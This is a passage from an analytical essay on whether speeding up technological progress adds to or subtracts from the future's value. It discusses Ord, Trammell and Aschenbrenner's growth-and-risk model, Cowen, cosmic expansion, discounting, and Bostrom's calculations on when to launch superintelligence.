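So a 1% speed-up reduces the future's total value by about 1%. In the earlier example, value rises from 1 to 1,000 over a thousand years and stays there for another 999,000. The speed-up adds about 5,000 units if the end date is fixed, but loses about 9.9 million if it also brings the end date closer.

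That loss assumes that the plateau also passes 1% faster, which is hard to justify because no progress remains to speed up. If the end instead comes 999,000 years after humanity reaches the ceiling, the speed-up shortens only the climb, and the loss is about 5,000 units.

### Betting on a fixed date

Ord doesn't estimate which kind of ending is more likely. He writes, "I am not arguing that advancing progress is a bad thing", and describes himself as an advocate for progress who has found a gap in the usual argument for it.

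The gap may not be hard to close. If p is the chance that the end date is fixed, the two cases combine to give:

expected gain = (p × final value per year − present value per year) × years advanced

If the final years are ten times as good as the present, an advancement is worthwhile as long as p is above 10%. Ord calls this a promising way to defend progress. A higher ceiling lowers the threshold. If value at the ceiling is a million times today's, p only has to be above one in a million. But if wellbeing rises only with the logarithm of income, life at the same ceiling is 5.6 times as good as now, and p must be above 18%.

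*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a later reply to Ord, adds that futures with an outside end are probably more valuable, because a civilisation that destroyed itself was probably badly governed, had probably not spread far through space, and ended early. It concedes that we should slow down if self-inflicted endings are 15 times as likely and futures with an outside end are only 10 times as valuable. But that concession wrongly compares the total value of each future, when an advancement adds or removes only a year or so in each. At odds of 15 to 1, an advancement breaks even if the last year before an outside end is worth 16 present years, however long that future is.

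Skipping a year through faster progress can also be good, even if the end comes a year sooner, if the present year does more harm than good. One reader of Ord's essay thought it does, because the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs the good in human lives, and thought that progress will eventually end factory farming. Ord replied that this could well be correct, but that it is very different from the usual case for progress.

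### Which endings move?

Ord's examples of fixed end dates are the Sun burning out and natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. His examples of end dates that move are man-made catastrophes such as nuclear war, the build-up of bureaucracy or decadence, and running out of resources too early.

Some of these could belong on the other list. Bureaucracy might build up with time rather than with progress, in which case its date would be fixed. The Sun's death would end only a civilisation that never left the Solar System. Progress could also postpone natural endings, for instance by letting people deflect asteroids. Ord accepts this but sees little to gain, because natural catastrophes are very unlikely to cause extinction. One estimate puts the risk below 1 in 870,000 a year.

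Resource exhaustion is the ending most directly connected to physical limits, and whether faster growth brings it closer depends on the kind of limit. A civilisation that reaches the limit of a flow, such as sunlight, can stay there until the flow stops, and reaching the limit sooner doesn't change when that happens. A fixed stock runs out sooner if growth is faster. For example, a deposit that lasts 154 years if use grows by 2% a year lasts only 95 at 4%.

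Even so, a fixed stock is not quite like the fatal invention. When humanity skips a year, it also skips that year's use of the resource, which is then left over for the end. If humanity lasts exactly as long as the stock does:

change in total value ≈ present yearly use × (final value per unit − present value per unit) × years advanced

Suppose people use the resource ten times as fast at the end as they do today. The amount saved by skipping a year now would then last only a tenth of a year, so the end comes about 0.9 years sooner. If each unit of the resource produces five times as much value by then, the advancement adds as much value as four years at today's level. If each unit produces only half as much, because rich people gain little from consuming more, the advancement loses half a year's value at today's level. If value per unit never changes, the advancement doesn't change the total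 value.

Faster progress can therefore be good even when it uses up a finite resource sooner, provided that people learn to get more value from each unit. Growth that only uses more of the resource lacks this benefit. Running out also might not be the end, since people could fall back on sunlight and accept a lower standard of living.

Some resources, such as the fuel in stars, run down whether or not anyone uses them, so a civilisation that reaches them sooner saves some of what would have been wasted.

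### Danger that comes with each year

Another reader doubted that anything done today could have predictable effects billions of years from now. A third replied that Ord's argument doesn't need a predictable future. The value humanity can expect consists of the value that comes before it first reaches some higher stage and the value that comes after. If the risk of extinction depends only on the current stage, jumping straight to the higher stage removes the first part and leaves the second unchanged.

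But this holds only if humanity would almost certainly have reached the higher stage anyway. If it might have died out on the way, the jump avoids that danger and could add far more than it loses.

Nick Bostrom distinguishes transition risk, the danger of taking a particular step, such as turning on a new kind of machine, from state risk, the danger of being in a certain condition, such as living with nuclear arsenals. State risk builds up with every year spent in that condition. Ord's fatal invention is an extreme transition risk.

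Suppose humanity faces only state risk, with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year until it becomes safe in 100 years. Its chance of survival is about 90.5%. If progress were twice as fast, humanity would be safe in 50 years and its chance would be about 95.1%. Reaching safety one year earlier would add about 0.09 percentage points to the original chance. If a plateau of a billion years followed, that gain in survival would be worth about 900,000 years at the ceiling, whereas arriving at the ceiling a year sooner is worth about one year.

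### Growing rich enough to be safe

In 2019 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a summer research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, posted a draft called *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. He later developed it with the economist Philip Trammell. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a simple model in which the danger each year depends only on the level of technology:

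cumulative risk = sum over all technology levels of (danger per year × years spent at that level)

chance of survival = e^(−cumulative risk)

As long as technology keeps improving, humanity passes through each level of technology once, and faster growth means fewer years at each. So faster growth can't raise the cumulative risk. Suppose the danger is 0.1% a year for 50 years, then 0.3% for 50 years, and then zero. The chance of survival is 82%. At double speed it is 90%, but the danger would triple after 25 years instead of 50, so people might well think faster growth had raised the risk.

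If the danger never falls towards zero, catastrophe is eventually certain at any steady pace of progress. It is also certain if technology stops improving, because the danger then stays constant and eventually kills everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returned the world to 1924. The danger might have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably go wrong.

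This simple model gives no reason to expect the danger to fall. In the full model, a planner decides each year how much output to consume and how much to give up for safety:

danger per year = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here A is the most people could consume with current technology, x is the share they actually consume, and δ̄, α and β are positive constants. Better technology raises the danger, and consuming a smaller share lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α, so people can always reduce the danger by keeping consumption constant and spending all further gains on safety.

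At first, people are poor and the planner lets them consume everything, so the danger rises. As they get richer, extra consumption adds less to their wellbeing and they have more to lose by dying. The planner then gives up more and more output for safety, and the danger falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve and have found similar patterns in pollution.

Whether the danger falls fast enough depends on γ, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, wellbeing approaches a maximum as consumption grows, and humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. Catastrophe is eventually certain if γ is 1, which means wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, or below 1, as with the square-root formula in Hanson's dice example. More consumption then stays so attractive that the planner never gives up enough of it to prevent catastrophe.

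Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a case where γ is 1.5, growth is 2% a year and the danger today is about 0.1% a year. The danger peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity's chance of surviving is about 65%. Suddenly advancing technology by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. If survival meant a billion years at the economic ceiling, this would add about 7 million expected years there. They chose some of the parameters to produce today's level of danger and others partly to make the graph clear, so the 65% is not a forecast.

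### Danger from the inventing itself

The results are less clear if the danger comes from developing new technologies. If each invention carries the same risk no matter how many others people are working on, faster growth brings the risks forward but leaves the total unchanged. If inventing several things at once is more dangerous than inventing them one by one, faster growth directly raises the total risk, though it may also motivate enough extra spending on safety to lower the total overall. If all the danger comes from inventing, the safest course is to stop developing new technologies.

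Suppose existing technology poses a constant danger each year, and inventing new technology adds a danger proportional to the square of the growth rate. Growing faster means fewer years at each level of technology but more danger in each year. The total danger on the way to any given level of technology is lowest at the growth rate where the two yearly dangers are equal. If they are equal at 2% growth, 2% is the safest rate. If existing technology is nine times as dangerous as inventing at 2% growth, the safest rate is 6%, and if inventing is nine times as dangerous, it is about 0.7%.

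Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in the abstract of their December 2025 version that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post about the paper, concludes that slowing progress usually makes catastrophe more likely. But the safest rate could be positive and still lower than today's, and to find out whether it is, we would need to know how much of the present danger comes from each source.

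The forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raises a related objection that stopping growth might be better than continuing if the danger is low now but will rise to a very high peak. Stopping while the danger is 0.01% a year would give humanity about 10,000 years on average. Someone who expects the danger never to fall should prefer to stop, but someone who expects safety after the peak should want to continue even at poor odds of surviving it, because the future could then be so much longer.

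### What if nobody pays for safety?

The model's optimistic result depends on a planner who responds sensibly to danger, though the planner may care little about the distant future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety policy improves on a fixed schedule instead. The danger is proportional to the level of technology but falls with the square of time as policy improves. If technology grows with the square root of time, humanity may survive. If it grows faster, with the square of time, the two effects cancel out, the danger stays constant, and catastrophe is eventually certain.

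Real governments also compete with each other. In the discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objected that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes a similar point about a lack of coordination, and adds that an AI system's values could become fixed before anyone realises growth is raising the risk.

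Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their result. They also stress that their model is not an argument against regulation, because in the model growth lowers the danger partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

Both Ord's argument and the simple model also assume that all progress speeds up together. One of Ord's readers pointed out that nobody can speed up everything at once, so every real choice favours some kinds of progress over others. Ord thinks favouring some kinds may be the better aim, but he warns that if advancing everything would be bad and advancing some parts would be good, advancing the rest must be worse than advancing everything. He suggests speeding up moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even delaying science, technology and economic growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that choosing between technologies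 can matter more than overall speed. For example, supporting vaccines while discouraging research that makes it easier to engineer pathogens may reduce the risk of pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research would.

It is often hard to tell in advance which technologies to favour. The physicists who first studied the atomic nucleus didn't know that their work would lead to weapons that could destroy cities.

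## When does speed still matter even though growth must end?

The argument that survival matters far more than speed assumes that the future could be very long and that everyone in it counts equally. Some people reject one of these assumptions, and others doubt that growth has a ceiling.

### If civilisation lasts only centuries

The economist Tyler Cowen argues in his book *Stubborn Attachments* that societies should maximise sustainable economic growth while respecting human rights. Like Ord, he gives wellbeing the same weight whenever it occurs, but he expects a much shorter future than Ord does. In *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (Conversations with Tyler, 2018), Wiblin asked whether output would level off once people had made the best use of all the matter within reach. Cowen replied that the world would end first. He thinks a major war is unlikely in any one year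 but nearly certain eventually.

Tyler Cowen's estimates of how long civilisation has left vary widely. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he recalled once putting it, half-jokingly, at 700 or 800 years. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called the same figure generous. But he told Wiblin that the chance of collapse within 1,000 years was at least 10%. If the risk were exactly 10% per thousand years and stayed constant, civilisation would last about 9,500 more years on average.

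Cowen accepts that his argument works only for futures of medium length. Growth has no time to compound if the end is very near. If the future could be extremely long, he told Dwarkesh Patel, people would end up caring only about safety. Foresight Institute's summary of his ideas, *Stubborn Attachments*, includes this problem with long futures among the argument's known problems.

Suppose the chance of extinction is 0.1% every year, however fast progress is. Humanity then lasts another 1,000 years on average, and for a trajectory of any shape:

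gain from a one-year advancement ≈ yearly risk × expected value of the future − present value per year

If the future is worth far more than the present year, the gain is about 0.1% of the future's value. With a million-year plateau, the gain would be about a millionth.

A permanent increase in the growth rate adds even more value. If value is proportional to output and output can reach at most a million times today's level, growing at 3% instead of 2% raises the expected value of this 1,000-year future by 24%. In a billion-year future, the same change raises expected value by only one part in 4.7 million.

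Faster growth adds the most value if civilisation ends before output reaches any ceiling. The table shows how much total value 3% growth would add over 2% growth if civilisation ended in exactly 700 years. The last two rows assume a constant population whose average income starts at 20 times subsistence.

| How value depends on output | No ceiling | Ceiling at 7,000 times today's output |
|---|---|---|
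| Value is proportional to output | 620 times as much | 43% more |
| Wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income | 34% more | 10% more |
| The same, but wellbeing can at most double | 2% more | 2% more |

The ceiling in the table is roughly the highest that Hein and Rudelle calculated for the Earth, and 2% growth would reach it in about 450 years. Cowen expects people to stay on Earth, and he told Patel that energy didn't seem to be a binding constraint there. If Hein and Rudelle are right, energy would become one well before his end date.

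The last row is close to Cowen's view of wellbeing. He told Wiblin that people could perhaps make life twice as good and quite a bit longer, but not a hundred times better. He also expects population to stabilise and then decline slightly. On those views, faster growth adds little to total wellbeing over 700 years. Cowen would probably reject total wellbeing as the measure, because he also values art, liberty and diversity, and thinks wealth supports them all.

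Wiblin's main objection was that if danger makes the future short, people can make it longer by reducing the danger. In the 1,000-year example, cutting the yearly risk by an eighth adds as much expected value as raising growth from 2% to 3%, and halving the risk makes the future 2.8 times as valuable. At this level of risk, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth only about as much as advancing progress by ten years, but if Ord's guess about the effort needed is right, that advancement would still take ten years' work by everyone alive.

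Cowen agreed that nuclear weapons are the most important issue, but said he didn't know what most people could do about them, whereas nearly anyone can work harder, save more or invent something. He also thinks growth usually makes societies safer, because poor countries get conquered, and he fears that many free countries would fall if the United States stopped growing. He said that halting technology would take a brutal totalitarian government, which might make nuclear war more likely. If he is right that growth reduces danger, it is worth pursuing even if the future could last a billion years, so the case doesn't depend on his short horizon.

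### What a year's delay costs in space

People who expect a very long future have a different reason to hurry, because about one part in five billion of the reachable universe becomes unreachable each year. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, rejects "a grand strategy of haste" because he thinks the share lost matters rather than the number of galaxies.

Setting out a year later is therefore about as bad as raising the risk of extinction by one in five billion. The share of the future's value lost this way doesn't shrink as the future gets longer, but the share lost by reaching a plateau late does. If the plateau lasts a billion years, reaching it a year late loses one part in a billion, five times the loss from galaxies that have moved out of reach. If it lasts 10 trillion years, reaching it a year late loses one part in 10 trillion, and the loss from those galaxies is 2,000 times larger.

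Each year's delay still loses an enormous amount in absolute terms. By Ord's estimates, the galaxies within reach give off as much energy as a billion Milky Ways, so a year's delay loses the equivalent of a fifth of the Milky Way. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for people settling our galaxy imply about 10³⁶ future lives, so a fifth of the galaxy would support about 2×10³⁵. But reducing the risk of extinction by more than one in five billion would do more good than bringing settlement forward by a year.

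### If other civilisations are expanding too

People would lose more by delaying if other civilisations were competing for the same galaxies. Robin Hanson and his co-authors use the term "grabby aliens" for civilisations that expand quickly and stop others from arising in the space they control. If such a civilisation is already on its way, people will lose every galaxy it settles first.

Suppose humanity and its rivals expand at the same speed, and rivals lie at similar distances in every direction. If humanity sets out a year later, each rival covers an extra half-year's travel before the two meet. The volume that humanity settles depends on the cube of its radius, so the proportional loss is three times as large as the loss in radius:

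share lost per year of delay ≈ 1.5 ÷ years until the civilisations meet

The speed of expansion cancels out of the formula, which ignores the expansion of the universe. The table compares the formula's results with Ord's figure for lost galaxies.

| Reason for the loss | Share of resources lost per year of delay | Delay worth one percentage point of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies moving out of reach | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years |
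| Rivals who meet us in 1 billion years | 1 in 670 million | 6.7 million years |
| Rivals who meet us in 100 million years | 1 in 67 million | 670,000 years |
| Rivals who meet us in 1 million years | 1 in 670,000 | 6,700 years |

So rivals would have to be very close before speed mattered more than safety. Astronomers have seen no rivals, but that is only weak evidence against the fastest ones, because they would arrive soon after the light from their departure. A civilisation that left a galaxy 100 million light-years away at 90% of the speed of light would get here only 11 million years after that light.

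Cowen, by contrast, told Wiblin that the lack of visible self-replicating probes strengthens the case for pessimism, presumably because it suggests that civilisations die before they spread. Wiblin replied that life might have begun only once. On either view, humanity is not racing other civilisations.

As with an AI takeover, losing galaxies to rivals matters in the long run only if the rivals would use them less well than people would. Cowen also gives two reasons for caution about expanding at all. People might do great harm to societies they take over in space, as European empires did on Earth, and expansion might attract attention and make us a target.

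### If later people count for less

Discounting later wellbeing has the same mathematical effect as a risk of extinction. Someone who discounts it by 3% a year weights the future as if humanity faced a 3% risk of extinction every year and so would last about 33 years on average. At that rate, a year at the Earth's ceiling, 450 years from now, would count for about one 600,000th as much as a year today.

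On this view, the plateau hardly matters. If value grows by 2% a year with output, reaching each level of output a year earlier makes the discounted future about 2% better, and the plateau reduces the future's total discounted value by less than 1%.

Cowen accepts discounting for money but not for wellbeing. He points out that at a discount rate of 5% or 7%, a nickel today can outweigh saving the whole world hundreds of years from now. At 7%, five cents now are worth more than a quadrillion dollars 556 years from now, about nine times the world's current yearly output. He also imagines astronauts who travel at nearly the speed of light and return in the distant future, having aged only a little. Discounting by the calendar would mean caring less about their welfare because their ship was faster.

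Others care mainly about people alive now and reach a similar conclusion without a discount rate. Jason Crawford, who writes about progress, says in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!* (Collier and Crawford) that he is neither a utilitarian nor an altruist. He wants progress so that he and everyone he cares about, now or in the future, can enjoy it. He adds that people in the progress movement tend to distrust conclusions drawn from extrapolating far into the future.

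Speeding up ordinary growth helps people alive today only modestly. The average person has about 40 years left. If incomes are growing by 2% a year, reaching each income level a year earlier raises her income by 2% in each of those years. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income and is zero at subsistence, this is worth about three extra months of life at today's level. She would gain far more if faster progress kept her alive.

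### The timing of superintelligence

Nick Bostrom makes that argument about AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure ageing as well as disease. If everyone then had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching such an AI now, rather than never, raises average life expectancy if:

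(1 − risk that it kills everyone) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. But few people would accept a gamble just because it raised their life expectancy. Bostrom notes that most would refuse a coin flip that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once.

The more realistic choice is between launching AI now and launching it later, after more work on safety. Waiting reduces the risk from AI, but people keep dying in the meantime. In most of Bostrom's calculations, the best delay is a few years at most, though it is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. He often finds it best to develop AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely, because researchers could learn most about safety from the finished system.

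Discounting can favour waiting here. A 3% discount rate makes the best delay longer, because most of the years that people might gain are far in the future, while the danger of the launch is immediate. The effect reverses if a successful launch would make life much better as well as longer, since delay then postpones the improvement.

Bostrom's model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It assumes that everyone has the same constant risk of death, about 2.5% a year, and so lives another 40 years on average. In reality, only about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, or 170,000 people a day, because most people are not yet old. If the initial risk is low, the model implies that reducing it by one percentage point is worth a delay of about five months. With the actual death rate, it is worth about a year and a half.

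In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom judged the same reduction to be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The two answers differ because the earlier paper counts everyone who might ever live, while the newer one counts only the years of life that existing people would lose to extinction.

Bostrom's newer answer considers only existing people. In the forum post *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he says he wouldn't argue that this is the correct stance, though it may be one part of a more plausible view. The paper leaves the interests of future generations to later work and makes no policy recommendations, but it lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as driving research underground. The mathematician Olle Häggström still reads it as a case for AI accelerationism, a position he describes in *Full speed ahead* as abhorrent in present circumstances.

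The paper also shows that existing people's interests conflict. The old and the sick gain most from an early launch, because they may not live to see a later one. Young and healthy people lose less by waiting for a safer system. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore tends to favour speed.

### If there is no ceiling

Every argument that physics limits growth relies on theories that could be wrong. Sandberg and Manheim's argument that value is finite assumes that there is only one universe to consider, nothing travels faster than light, and nobody can escape the limits of thermodynamics. If one of these assumptions failed in the right way, growth might never have to stop.

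Even a tiny chance of unlimited growth can dominate a calculation of expected value. Suppose humanity lasts another 10,000 years. With a ceiling a million times above today's level, the total value of the future is about 10 billion times that of the present year. If value instead grew by 2% a year, the total would be about 5×10⁸⁷ times. So even a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of unlimited growth would contribute more expected value than all the futures with a ceiling. A one-year advancement would then make the future about 2% better in expectation.

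Even if growth could be unlimited, speed would not necessarily matter more than survival. Extinction would end that growth too, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would still be worth about as much as bringing growth forward by half a year. Survival could matter even more if unlimited growth depended on discoveries that might take thousands of years.

It is also hard to accept that such a small chance should settle the matter. If humanity lasted a million years, a chance of 1 in 10⁸⁵⁰⁰ would be enough to settle it, and we could not determine from any evidence whether the true chance was higher or lower than that. People could always outweigh an argument by imagining a larger reward. If growth never ended, any plan with some chance of success would have infinite expected value, so a safe plan would look no better than a reckless one.

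The problem resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. Cowen told Patel that he distrusts such reasoning when people use it to put space settlement ahead of everything else. His own case for growth also relies on expected value, but with much larger probabilities. In his example, history has a 63% chance of progress and a 37% chance of decline, and he argues that the possible gains still outweigh the possible losses.

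One response is to ignore extremely small probabilities, as Sandberg and Manheim suggest. That would apply to a chance of 1 in 10⁷⁷, but the chance that current physics is wrong about some limit could easily be 1 in 1,000, which is too large to ignore. Crawford says people in the progress movement often refuse to assign probabilities when there are too many unknowns. That avoids false precision, but it leaves them no way to weigh unlimited growth against a danger that people can estimate.

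The assumption that value grows in proportion to output is easier to doubt. If the population stays constant and wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, 10,000 years of 2% growth would make life about 67 times as good as it is today, rather than 10⁸⁶ times. A 1 in 1,000 chance of such growth would then raise the expected value of the future by only about half a percent.
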